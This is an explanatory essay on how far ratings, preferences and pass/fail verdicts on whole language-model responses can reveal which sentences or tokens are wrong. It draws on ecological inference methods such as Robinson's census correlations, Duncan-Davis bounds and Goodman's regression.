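# What feedback on whole responses can and cannot show about tokens and internal features

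## What does a verdict on a whole response leave unsaid?

Response-level feedback is a single judgment on a language model's complete response. It can be a rating, a preference between two responses, or a verdict on whether the final answer is right. Developers train language models largely on these judgments, and researchers use them to study how models behave. Both often draw conclusions from them about part of a response or part of the model, such as that one sentence was the error, that one word led to the reward, or that raters like a particular feature. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that researchers interpret as representing a concept. Whether judgments of whole responses can support such conclusions is a statistical question. Social scientists argued over a version of it long before language models existed, when they had vote totals for districts and wanted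 to know how particular groups of people had voted.

### How models learn from judgments

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

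Language models first learn to predict the next token, often from 5 to 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books and code, according to Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on how developers turn these models into assistants. Developers then train the model to reproduce example answers. In both stages every token has its own target, because the training text supplies the correct next token. When developers start training on judgments of whole responses, individual tokens no longer have their own targets.

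In preference training, a person or another AI model sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such picks. It is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a whole response. Under the standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

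where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. In the usual design, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in code, the number comes from the model's internal state at the last token. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy toward responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the pairs themselves. Either way the judge has contributed one choice per pair. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made this recipe standard, drew its comparisons from 33,000 prompts, by Lambert's count.

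For mathematics and programming, developers often don't need raters. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs tests on the code, and returns 1 or 0. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, accounts for a growing share of training. Each 1 or 0 can cover a very long response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on dividing a final reward among the actions that led to it, reports that solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens on one set of competition problems. In one experiment with software-writing agents, the average attempt used about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns.

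Group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm, illustrates how coarse this feedback is. In the form Zhang gives, the software samples several responses to one problem, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and applies the difference to every token in that response. If two of eight responses are right, every token in those two gets +0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25.

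All of this is outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result. Process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step. Annotators mark every line of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and developers train a process reward model to predict the marks. An outcome reward model can be mistaken for a process reward model because it can also output a number at every token, but its developers made the training labels by copying the response's one verdict onto each token. If the final answer was right, a mistake in the middle of the working is also labeled "correct". Lambert notes that this kind of training does not capture reasoning errors.

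### Robinson's illiteracy figures

Ecological inference is the estimation of facts about individuals from data on groups. "Ecological" here refers to areas on a map, not to nature. The sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* showed how badly it can go wrong. In many well-known studies of the time, researchers had correlated percentages across areas, such as the share of immigrants and the crime rate, although they wanted to know about individuals.

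Robinson used 1930 US census data on 97 million people aged ten and over to compute the correlation between race and illiteracy in two ways. Across the Census Bureau's nine regions, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was .946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was .203. The relationship was real (about 16% of Black people were illiterate, against just under 3% of white people), but it looked nearly five times as strong across regions as across individuals.

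The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was negative across regions but positive across individuals. Across regions it was −.619, so regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Across individuals it was +.118. About 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3% of people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle where the native-born were more literate. Anyone who concluded from the regional figure that immigrants were less likely to be illiterate was wrong, and later writers called this kind of error the ecological fallacy.

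The reason is that Robinson needed only each region's totals by race and by literacy to compute the regional correlation, while the individual correlation depends on how many residents of each race were literate. Many different counts fit the same totals. The first row below gives the census counts for New England in thousands, and the other two rows are invented counts with the same totals.

| New England, 1930 (thousands) | Black, illiterate | Black, literate | White, illiterate | White, literate |
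|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census count | 4 | 72 | 240 | 6,386 |
| Every Black resident literate | 0 | 76 | 244 | 6,382 |
| Every Black resident illiterate | 76 | 0 | 168 | 6,458 |

Someone who sees only the totals (76 Black, 6,626 white, 244 illiterate, 6,458 literate) cannot tell these rows apart. More data of the same kind would not help, because even perfectly accurate totals would fit every row. The totals do rule out some possibilities, and statisticians call the lowest and highest remaining values *bounds*.

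Robinson also gave the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation. Write r for the correlation across individuals, r_e for the correlation across regions, and r_w for the average correlation among people inside the same region. Let η_X and η_Y, both between 0 and 1, measure how strongly each characteristic clusters by region. Robinson's equation then rearranges to

r = η_X η_Y · r_e + √(1 − η_X²) · √(1 − η_Y²) · r_w

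The individual correlation combines a pattern between regions with a pattern within them, and group data contain only the first. For foreign birth, r is .118 while r_e is negative, so r_w must be larger than .118 to make up the difference. Within regions, immigrants were more often illiterate, as one would expect, but the regional data didn't show this. For r_e to equal r, the correlation within regions would have to be at least as strong as in the whole country, which Robinson thought practically never happens. The regional correlation also depends on where the borders are. When 48 states replaced the nine regions, Robinson's .946 fell to .773, although the population's literacy was the same.

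Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between people. Many social scientists accepted this, and *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* recounts how work with aggregate data then nearly stopped. In one respect this was an overreaction, because individual data that ignore people's surroundings can also mislead. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Response*, reanalysed the census Robinson had used and found that who lived in each state did not fully explain the differences in illiteracy between states. State laws that segregated schools had strong effects, most of all on Black residents. Once the analysis allowed for differences between states, the individual-level link between race or birthplace and illiteracy shrank considerably.

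Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give a modern example from the 1968 presidential election, when George Wallace ran on a segregationist platform. Wallace did worse in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, but better in such counties in North Carolina. In a survey of the time, 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. The extra votes in North Carolina came from white voters, who supported Wallace more heavily where more of their neighbors were Black. To infer from the county returns that Black North Carolinians favored Wallace, one would have to assume that white voters' average support for him was the same whatever the racial mix of the county. That is an instance of the constancy assumption, and it was false in North Carolina.

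### From districts to responses

The voting example closely parallels judgments of language model responses. A response is like a district, and its parts (tokens, longer spans or reasoning steps) are like the voters. A kind of part, such as a citation, a hedge or a line of arithmetic, is like a demographic group. A flaw in a part is like a vote for Wallace, and the judgment on the whole response is like the district's result.

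For a district the arithmetic is exact. As Kuriwaki and McCartan put it in their "accounting identity", the overall vote share equals each group's share of the population times that group's rate of support, added up over the groups. Take a response in which 40% of the sentences are citations, and suppose for the moment that the rating reveals the fraction of flawed sentences. Then

fraction flawed = 0.4 × (flaw rate among citations) + 0.6 × (flaw rate among the rest)

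The overall error fraction gives one equation for two unknowns, the error rate among the citations and the error rate in the rest of the response. A fraction of 0.3 could mean that three quarters of the citations are wrong and everything else is fine, or that every citation is accurate and half of the rest is wrong.

The Wallace mistake is also possible with ratings of whole responses. Suppose responses with many hedges ("it may be that...") get low ratings. Raters may dislike hedges, or the model may hedge mostly on hard questions, where its other sentences are more often false. In the second case, the hedges, like the Black residents of North Carolina in the Wallace example, are present where the bad result occurs but not responsible for it.

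Feedback on a language model's response reveals less about the parts than a vote total does in three respects, and more in one. The most serious difference is that a vote total is a count, while nobody has written down how a rating depends on the parts of a response. It may follow the average quality of the sentences, their sum, or a rule under which one bad sentence is enough to make the whole rating low. Three stars out of five could mean that the response is mediocre throughout, or that it is excellent except for one dangerous error. As Lambert explains, developers collect preference data because they cannot write down what people want from a response. A rating may also depend on properties of the whole response, such as its length. Reward models tend to score longer responses higher, to the point that training on the scores makes models wordy. A preference between two responses gives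 less information than a rating does, since it only ranks them.

Parts of a text also depend on each other far more than voters do. Where people live affects their schooling and their politics, as Robinson's census data and the Wallace vote both show, but each person's vote counts the same whoever else votes. The token "not" is neither good nor bad apart from its sentence, and a line of algebra can follow correctly from the line above yet be false because that line was false. A text also has no natural division into parts, as a population has into people. Dividing it into tokens poses a different problem from dividing it into steps, much as Robinson's figures changed depending on whether people were grouped by region or by state.

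Unlike a secret ballot, a response can be read sentence by sentence. Anyone can also check each claim, or change a sentence and ask for a new verdict, so the comparison overstates how much is hidden. But these are extra sources of evidence, and an analyst who has only a file of responses and their scores has not used them.

### Three questions about a part

Someone who calls a particular sentence "the problem" with a bad response could be saying which part has the property at issue (such as being false), which part caused the verdict, or which part training should make more or less likely. Researchers often use the word "credit" loosely enough to cover all three. Zhang objects to this and wants separate names for how well a part predicts the outcome, how plausible it looks and what difference it made.

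For example, a prompt asks how many grams of flour 24 biscuits need if 10 biscuits need 250 grams. The right answer is 600. An automatic checker compares the last number written in digits with 600. The model writes four sentences in which the last such number is 180, so the checker fails the response.

| Sentence | Is it false? | Did it cause the failure? | Should training make it more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
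| Each biscuit needs 250 ÷ 10 = 25 grams. | No | No | Yes |
| So 24 biscuits need 24 × 25 = 600 grams. | No | No | Yes |
| That is roughly two pounds of flour. | Yes | No | No |
| Bake them at 180 °C. | No | Yes | Not with this checker |

The sentence about pounds is false, since 600 grams is about 1.3 pounds, but deleting it would not change the verdict. The baking advice is sound, yet it caused the response to fail, because without it the same checker would have found 600 and passed the response. The two lines of arithmetic are correct, played no part in the failure, and are the sentences worth encouraging. Nobody could work out any of this from the verdict "incorrect" alone, and an algorithm that applies one number to every token would make all four sentences less likely.

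Each question also needs different evidence. Reading and fact-checking can show which sentences are false. To find out what a sentence caused, we have to compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on what replaces the sentence and on whether the rest of the response stays fixed or the model writes it again. What training should encourage also depends on the policy. If the model already divides 250 by 10 every time, rewarding that line gains nothing. If it often multiplies by mistake, the line is useful to reward because it makes a right answer more likely. A true sentence may not be worth encouraging, since "24 is an even number" is true but doesn't help find the amount of flour. Lambert makes the same point about process reward models, whose labels record whether a step is correct. A step can be correct without the model being on the right path.

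A better checker would fix only part of the problem. One that picked out the stated quantity of flour would pass the response, which would reward the two lines of arithmetic but also the false sentence about pounds.

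## What follows about the parts with no further assumptions?

A grader could check every claim in a response and report the share that are wrong, but not which ones. An analyst could then sort the claims into kinds, such as those that state a number and those that don't. The analyst would have the equivalent of a district's vote total and its census figures. From these, the analyst can usually work out only a range for how often the numerical claims are wrong. The range is wider if the grader gives only a verdict, such as a star rating or a "pass".

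### Bounds from a count of errors

Let x be the share of claims that are numerical and y the share of all claims that are wrong. Write a for the error rate among the numerical claims and b for the error rate among the others. In these terms the accounting identity is

y = x·a + (1 − x)·b

Solving for the unknown a gives

a = (y − (1 − x)·b) / x

The analyst knows only that b, being a rate, lies between 0 and 1. The numerical error rate is highest if b is 0, which means that all the errors are in numerical claims. It is lowest if b is 1, which means that every other claim is wrong. Since a must also lie between 0 and 1,

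max(0, (y − (1 − x)) / x) ≤ a ≤ min(1, y / x)

The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published bounds of this kind in 1953, three years after Robinson's paper. The bounds hold no matter how the errors came about. They are also as tight as the totals allow, because for every value inside them, some value of b makes the identity true, if we ignore that claims come in whole numbers.

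If a response has 20 claims and 5 are numerical, x is 0.25. If 4 claims are wrong, y is 0.2 and the upper bound on the numerical error rate is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. The lower bound is 0, because all four errors could be among the other 15 claims. If 16 claims are wrong, at least one must be numerical because only 15 are not, so the numerical error rate lies between 0.2 and 1.

| Wrong claims out of 20 | Error rate among the 5 numerical claims | Error rate among the 15 others |
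|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.27 |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.73 to 1 |
| 19 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.93 to 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |

The bounds are tighter for the more common kind. *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (Cho and Manski, 2008) reproduces an example from Duncan and Davis that shows the same imbalance. Of the 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940, 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. From these totals alone, the share of nonwhite women in domestic service could be anything from 0 to 100%. For white women it had to be between 1.6% and 8.8%, because even if every employed nonwhite woman worked in domestic service, the other 6,073 domestic workers had to be white.

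People who study responses often want to know whether one particular claim is right, but the totals are close to useless for this. A single claim is a kind with x = 1/20, for which the formula gives bounds of 0 and 1 at every error count from 1 to 19. The total therefore shows whether that claim is right only when all 20 claims are right or all 20 are wrong.

Cho and Manski describe a proposal to make a best guess by choosing the split of errors that could arise in the most ways. They present it as a rule for reasoning with little information and warn that it won't always give the right answer. Here, there are 4,845 ways to choose which 4 of the 20 claims are wrong, and 2,275 of them put exactly one error among the numerical claims, more than any other split. The proposal therefore gives a numerical error rate of 0.2. This equals the error rate of the whole response because treating every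 arrangement as equally likely means assuming that numerical claims are no more error-prone than others, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

### Which responses narrow the bounds

The distance between the upper and lower bounds on a is the smallest of x, 1 − x, y and 1 − y, divided by x. So the range is narrow when nearly all the claims are numerical. If 18 of the 20 claims are numerical and 4 are wrong, the numerical error rate must be between 0.11 and 0.22. The two remaining claims could both be right or both be wrong, so the error rate for non-numerical claims could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. The range for a is also narrow when nearly all the claims are right or nearly all are wrong, as the top and bottom rows of the table show.

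*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2026) derives the matching result for a difference between two groups over many neighborhoods. In that result, the totals become more informative as each neighborhood becomes more uniform, either in who lives there or in the outcome. If every neighborhood contains only one group, the difference is known exactly. The equivalent for responses would be that some contain only numerical claims and the rest contain none. Most real responses mix different kinds of sentences, and the typical response, which gets some things right and some wrong, also has the least informative score.

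The totals from a single mixed response can never show that numerical claims are wrong more often than the others, because both error rates could always equal the overall rate, y. For example, if 4 of 20 claims are wrong, the errors could be 1 of the 5 numerical claims and 3 of the 15 others, which is 20% of each.

Several responses together can give slightly tighter bounds if the analyst keeps their scores separate. Suppose two responses each make 20 claims, 5 of them numerical, and the first has 4 errors while the second has 16. The first then contains between 0 and 4 wrong numerical claims, and the second between 1 and 5. Together they contain between 1 and 9 wrong numerical claims out of 10, an error rate of 0.1 to 0.9. If the analyst had first merged the responses into 40 claims with 20 errors, the range would be 0 to 1.

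Collecting more responses of the same sort does not narrow the range of possible error rates. Each new response adds one equation and two more unknowns, as Cho and Manski explain for voting precincts. If each response has 20 claims, 5 of them numerical, and 4 errors, the numerical error rate can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, whether there is one response or ten thousand.

### When the grader gives a verdict instead of a count

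Most feedback on language models gives less information than an error count. If a rater only approves or rejects a response, what the verdict implies about its claims depends on the aggregation rule, which is how the quality of the parts determines the judgment on the whole.

Some tasks come close to a rule of "bad if any part is bad". One invalid step spoils a proof. If a rater applies this rule strictly and without mistakes, approval clears every part of the response. Rejection shows only that at least one part is bad. In the 20-claim response, the culprit could be numerical or not, and there could be one error or twenty. (Verdicts on many overlapping responses can sometimes be combined to find it.)

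Under the opposite rule, a response is good if any part of it is good. Someone who asks for ways to fix a jammed printer, for example, may be satisfied if one suggestion works. A rejection then means that every suggestion was bad, while an approval means only that at least one was good. An analyst who interpreted these approvals under the first rule would conclude that all 20 suggestions work, even if 19 were useless.

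Both rules are extreme cases of a threshold rule, under which the rater tolerates up to a certain number of wrong claims and rejects any response with more. Tolerating none gives "bad if any part is bad", and tolerating 19 out of 20 gives "good if any part is good". The bounds on the error rate of the 5 numerical claims in the response are as follows.

| Wrong claims the rater tolerates | Numerical error rate if the rater approves | Numerical error rate if the rater rejects |
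|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 1 |
| 5 to 14 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 15 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 19 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

A strict rater's approvals and a lenient rater's rejections both narrow the range of possible numerical error rates. If the rater tolerates between 5 and 14 errors, neither verdict does, because an approved response could have all five numerical claims wrong and a rejected one could have all five right.

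Preferences between two responses show just as little about their parts. Suppose a judge always prefers the response with fewer errors, and each response again makes 20 claims, 5 of them numerical. Response A gets all its numerical claims wrong and everything else right, for 5 errors. Response B gets all its numerical claims right but makes 6 errors elsewhere. The judge applies this simple rule correctly and picks A, but anyone who inferred that A's numerical claims were more reliable than B's would conclude the opposite of the truth.

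Numerical ratings have a similar problem if some claims matter more than others. Suppose the rating gives a weighted share of errors, in which a numerical claim counts half as much as any other claim. The weights in the 20-claim response total 5 × 0.5 + 15 = 17.5. If all five numerical claims and one other claim are wrong, the weighted share is (2.5 + 1) / 17.5 = 0.2. An analyst who believes that every claim counts equally would infer four errors and put the numerical error rate between 0 and 0.8, when the true rate is 1. The Duncan-Davis bounds require no assumption about which claims are wrong, but the analyst must know how the score was calculated.

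For most human ratings, nobody knows what rule the rater used to get from the claims to a verdict. If the analyst is sure that the rater uses some threshold but not which one, approval rules out only the case in which all 20 claims are wrong, and rejection rules out only the case in which all 20 are right. If the verdict might also depend on the response's length or tone, or if raters sometimes reward a pleasant falsehood, even those two conclusions fail. An analyst can learn about the rule by having someone check every claim in a sample of responses and comparing the results with the verdicts, but those checks are direct evidence about the parts, which the verdicts alone don't provide.

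### How far weak assumptions narrow the range

From here on, we again assume that the score reveals the share of wrong claims. An analyst who finds the range too wide can add an assumption and see which values remain. In *Regressions, Short and Long*, Cross and Manski (2000) worked out the exact set of possible values for a more general version of the problem, with more than two groups or outcomes. This version covers a grader who marks claims as right, imprecise or wrong. They then studied exclusion restrictions, which assume that some characteristic makes no difference and which shrink the set, in many cases to a single value.

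Assume that numerical claims have the same error rate in the two responses with 4 and 16 errors. The first response limits that rate to between 0 and 0.8 and the second to between 0.2 and 1, so it must be between 0.2 and 0.8. Now assume that the other claims also have the same error rate in both responses. No pair of rates fits, because the responses have the same mix of claims and would then have the same number of errors. Cho and Manski point out that an assumption must be false if it leaves no possible values. But an assumption can fit the totals perfectly and still be wrong.

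A milder option is to assume only the direction of a difference, such as that numerical claims are at least as error-prone as the other claims in the same response. Their error rate then cannot be below the overall rate. This raises the lower bound on their error rate from 0 to 0.2 when there are 4 errors, and from 0.2 to 0.8 when there are 16. The upper bounds stay at 0.8 and 1. Because the analyst has assumed that numerical claims are no better than the others, they cannot present that as a finding.

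Elzayn and colleagues developed this approach, called monotone ecological inference, for data on many neighborhoods. They consider two directions: whether members of a group do better or worse than their neighbors, and whether people in the same group do better or worse where the group is more common. As an example, they use totals for 3,115 counties to estimate the difference in COVID-19 vaccination rates between Republican and other voters in the United States at the end of 2021. Without assumptions, the Republican rate could be anywhere from 77.4 percentage points lower to 52.8 points higher than the rate for other voters.

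In a 2025 preprint of the work, Elzayn and colleagues show how much assuming each direction narrows the range. Republicans tended to live in counties with lower vaccination rates. If party made no difference within counties, this alone would put them 5.5 points behind. Assuming that Republicans were also less likely than their neighbors to get vaccinated makes the gap at least 5.5 points, which removes nearly half of the original range. A straight line through the county figures suggests a gap of 47.9 points. If everyone, whatever their party, was less likely to get vaccinated in more Republican counties, fitting that line attributes some of the effect of place to party, so the true gap is at most 47.9 points. This second assumption on its own removes just over a fifth of the range. Under both assumptions, the gap is between 5.5 and 47.9 points, about a third of the original range.

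The analyst can reach this narrower range by assuming only that the two differences go in the same direction, which Elzayn and colleagues call contextual reinforcement. The county data then determine the direction. The assumption is plausible for vaccination because local norms and policies in a county full of skeptics may discourage everyone there from getting vaccinated. Elzayn and colleagues also checked it against matched health and voter records for about 1.3 million people, and both differences were negative. The records were not representative enough to estimate the national gap, but they could support an assumption about its direction. A modest sample of checked claims could support a similar assumption for responses.

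Contextual reinforcement is less convincing for some kinds of text. Hedged claims may be wrong less often than flat assertions in the same response, because they commit to less. But if the model hedges mainly on hard questions, both kinds of claim will be wrong more often in responses with many hedges. The difference within responses and the difference between responses then go in opposite directions, and an analyst who assumed reinforcement could wrongly conclude that hedged claims are less reliable than flat assertions.

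In *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2019) instead assume that each group's average rate changes linearly with the group's share. An example adapted from their preprint shows why this helps. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong on average, whatever the share x of numerical claims. Under the linear assumption, the average error rate among the other claims is 0.1 + w·x for some unknown slope w. The accounting identity then makes the numerical error rate 0.1 − w·(1 − x). Neither rate can be negative, so w can be at most 0.1 (from the numerical rate when x is close to 0) and at least −0.1 (from the other claims' rate when x is close to 1). In responses where a quarter of the claims are numerical, their average error rate must therefore be between 0.025 and 0.175, while the Duncan-Davis bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.4.

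This is a large gain from an assumption that still lets the rates vary, but it relies on the lines staying straight from one extreme mix to the other. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,430 datasets with known true answers. In the 88% that met their rule for using it, the ranges were about 44% narrower than the Duncan-Davis bounds on average and contained the truth about 99% of the time. They used the Duncan-Davis bounds for the other 12%. This is the best evidence that a weak assumption can be both useful and safe, but it comes from population data. How error rates vary with the mix of claims in a language model's responses is a separate empirical question.

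School data gave a far less encouraging result. In *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, Moon (2025) tried to bound the difference in exam pass rates between white and nonwhite students in Rhode Island who had the same economic disadvantage status and the same English learner status. The public data give the share of students with each characteristic, but not the share with two or three of them at once. For mathematics, among students who were neither disadvantaged nor learning English, the white pass rate could be from 97 points lower to 90 points higher than the nonwhite rate. For the other combinations, the range was the full −100 to 100. Moon then assumed that disadvantaged students pass no more often than otherwise similar students in the same county. This narrowed the first range to −91 to 90, and the others changed little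 or not at all.

The study's ranges were especially wide for two reasons. Moon combined the school districts into just four counties to keep the computation manageable, which hides most of the differences in who attends which school. The overlap between characteristics was also unknown. This second problem largely disappears with responses, because anyone can read the text and count the claims that are both numerical and hedged.

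Moon also argues that without further restrictions such data can never rule out a difference of zero. This is true of a single county with a mix of students, or a single response with a mix of claims, but not of a whole population. If one response makes only numerical claims, all wrong, and another makes no numerical claims and has no errors, the totals show that the numerical claims in these two responses had a higher error rate than the other claims.

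Moon's data did rule out the assumption that students with the same characteristics had the same pass rate in every county, because no such set of rates would fit the totals. Analysts often make this kind of assumption to get a single estimate instead of a range. Regression across many groups can supply such an estimate, but Kuriwaki and McCartan stress that it is valid only under further conditions, such as adequate control for other differences between the groups.

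## When can comparing many responses show which kinds of text are at fault?

Bounds use each response separately. If responses contain different amounts of some kind of text, an analyst can also check whether responses with more of it score worse. In 1953 the statistician Leo Goodman turned this comparison into a method that gives one estimate instead of a range. The estimate can be accurate, but it can also attribute errors to sentences that are never wrong.

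### Goodman's regression

Suppose numerical claims are wrong 30% of the time and other claims 10% of the time. If a tenth of the claims in a response are numerical, its overall error rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%. The rate rises to 14% if a fifth are numerical and to 16% if three tenths are. An analyst who sees only these shares and overall rates can calculate the 30% and the 10%.

To do so, the analyst rearranges the accounting identity, y = x·a + (1 − x)·b, as

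y = b + (a − b)·x

which is the equation of a straight line. The analyst plots each response's overall error rate y against its numerical share x and fits a line through the points. In this example the line is y = 0.1 + 0.2x. A response with no numerical claims (x = 0) would have an error rate of 0.1, so that is the estimate of b. A response with nothing but numerical claims (x = 1) would have an error rate of 0.3, so that is the estimate of a. Real points scatter, and analysts usually choose the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to them.

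No response in the example is more than 30% numerical, so estimating *a* requires extending the line far beyond the data. This can give impossible values. Ansolabehere and Rivers (1995), in *Bias in Ecological Regression*, fitted such a line to state figures from the 1930 census that Robinson had used. Their estimate of the illiteracy rate among the foreign-born was about −10%, when the true rate was about 10%.

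Goodman advised against using the method where its assumptions fail. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, recounts that later researchers often ignored this advice because they had no better method. After the US Supreme Court endorsed the method in a 1986 voting rights case, expert witnesses regularly used it to estimate how racial groups had voted.

### The constancy assumption

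Goodman's regression doesn't need every response to have the same error rates. Let response i have a numerical error rate of a + uᵢ and a rate of b + vᵢ for its other claims, where a and b are the averages over all responses. The accounting identity becomes

yᵢ = b + (a − b)·xᵢ + [uᵢ·xᵢ + vᵢ·(1 − xᵢ)]

If uᵢ and vᵢ average zero among responses with any given numerical share, so does the whole bracket. The average scores then lie on the line, and we can locate it with enough responses. This condition is called the constancy assumption, and it means that a kind of text has the same average error rate whether it is common or rare in a response. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026) prove in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* that a condition of this sort is enough to identify the averages.

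The condition also covers response length. If the model makes more errors per claim in long responses, a line fitted with equal weight on every response estimates error rates averaged over responses rather than over claims. Weighting responses by their number of claims can fix this if error rates are unrelated to composition once each claim counts equally.

The rates within one response remain unknown even if the assumption holds. All the responses share the two averages, a and b, so each new response helps to estimate them. But each response also has its own uᵢ and vᵢ, and its score gives only their weighted sum. Suppose half the claims in a response are numerical and its error rate is 0.3, but the line predicts 0.2. Its numerical claims may have an error rate of 0.5 instead of 0.3, or its other claims may have a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1. Scoring more responses would not show which explanation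 is right. McCartan and Kuriwaki can calculate ranges for single units under additional assumptions, but more data doesn't shrink those ranges to a point.

### How the line can blame the wrong sentences

Suppose that hedged sentences are never wrong. On harder questions, the model hedges more and also gets more of its unhedged sentences wrong. For simplicity, let the error rate of the unhedged sentences equal the share of sentences that are hedged. Three responses of equal length then look like this.

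| Hedged share | Error rate, hedged | Error rate, unhedged | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

The analyst sees only the first and last columns. The best-fitting line is y = 0.033 + 0.6x, which implies error rates of about 63% for hedged sentences and 3% for unhedged ones. The true rates are 0% and about 19%. Using this estimate to train the model to hedge less would discourage its most reliable sentences.

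It is hard to tell from the data that the estimates are wrong. The line passes within 0.7 percentage points of every score. The Duncan-Davis bounds, combined over the three responses, allow anything from 0 to 77% for hedged sentences and from 0 to 19% for unhedged ones, so both wrong estimates are well inside them. An estimate outside the bounds would have been a sign that the constancy assumption was false, as Kuriwaki and McCartan point out, but an estimate inside them doesn't show that it is true.

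With many more responses, the analyst might notice that the points follow a slight curve, but even this clue can be missing. Suppose that hedged and unhedged sentences in the same response are always equally likely to be wrong, at a rate of 5% plus half the hedged share. The error rates are then 10%, 15% and 20%, which lie on a straight line. Goodman's regression estimates an error rate of 55% for hedged sentences and 5% for unhedged ones, although the two rates are equal in every response. Elff et al. (2008), in *Ignoramus Ignorabimus*, call it the basic dilemma of ecological inference that its methods need assumptions nobody can test without the missing individual data. McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a test for departures from the straight-line pattern, but they describe its power as limited.

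The same problem arose with the 1968 Wallace vote in North Carolina. White support for Wallace rose with a county's Black share, just as the error rate of unhedged sentences rises with the share of hedged sentences here. The line relating Wallace's vote to Black share therefore sloped upward, wrongly suggesting that his support came from Black voters.

### Predicting the direction of the mistake

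Knowledge from outside the scores can help to predict such a mistake. Ansolabehere and Rivers worked out how far the estimated gap between two groups will be off if each group's rate changes in a straight line with the first group's share. In the terms used for responses,

error in the estimated gap = A × (slope of the hedged rate) + B × (slope of the unhedged rate)

A slope is the change in a group's true error rate for each unit of change in the hedged share. A and B depend only on the shares, so the analyst can calculate them. In the hedging example, A is 0.17 and B is 0.79. The error rate of hedged sentences is always zero, so its slope is 0. The error rate of unhedged sentences rises one for one with the hedged share, so its slope is 1. The formula therefore gives an error of 79 points in the estimated gap, which shows hedged sentences as 60 points worse when they are actually 19 points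 better.

Ansolabehere and Rivers also show that if the regression weights units by size, the estimate for the rarer group is always further off. In the example, hedges make up a fifth of the sentences. The estimate for hedges is 63 points too high, while the estimate for the other sentences is 16 points too low. This is a problem for studying responses because the suspect kind of text is often the rarer one.

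An analyst who doesn't know the slopes may still be able to set plausible limits on them. In a 1982 county election in South Carolina, the regression implied that support for a Black candidate was 65 points higher among Black voters than among white voters. Ansolabehere and Rivers thought white voters in mostly Black areas probably supported the candidate more than other white voters did. Using rough limits on the two slopes, they estimated that the gap was between 20 and 52 points. This estimate depends on the limits, which came from judgment as well as data. For language models, checking a sample of sentences could provide better limits.

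### Controlling for the difficulty of the question

The constancy assumption is often implausible for a mixed collection of responses. In McCartan and Kuriwaki's election example, it would mean that white voters in Seattle have the same preferences as white voters in a heavily Republican rural county in Georgia. A weaker version requires constancy only among units that are alike in certain measured characteristics (covariates). For responses, one covariate could be question difficulty. Hedged sentences could then have different error rates on easy and hard questions, as long as, among questions of the same difficulty, their average error rate didn't depend on the share of sentences that were hedged.

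McCartan and Kuriwaki also give a stricter condition that is easier to think about. Applied to text, the condition holds if, once you know that a sentence is hedged and how hard the question was, learning which response it came from would not help you predict whether it is wrong.

Suppose hedged sentences are still never wrong, while unhedged ones are wrong 10% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones. Four responses of equal length have the following scores.

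| Question | Hedged share | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Easy | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.15 |

A single line through all four points gives error rates of 23.5% for hedged sentences and 8.5% for unhedged ones, which wrongly suggests again that the hedged sentences are at fault. If the analyst fits separate lines for easy and hard questions, both lines fall to zero at a hedged share of 1 and give unhedged error rates of 10% and 30%, respectively. Weighting these two rates by the number of unhedged sentences in each group gives the correct overall unhedged rate of 18.6%.

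This works because the hedged share differs between questions of equal difficulty. In the earlier example, difficulty fixed the hedged share exactly, so no line could separate the two kinds of sentence. Kuriwaki and McCartan describe this trade-off for the Wallace vote. Controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860 would make constancy more believable, but that share predicts the modern Black share so closely that too little variation would remain for a stable estimate.

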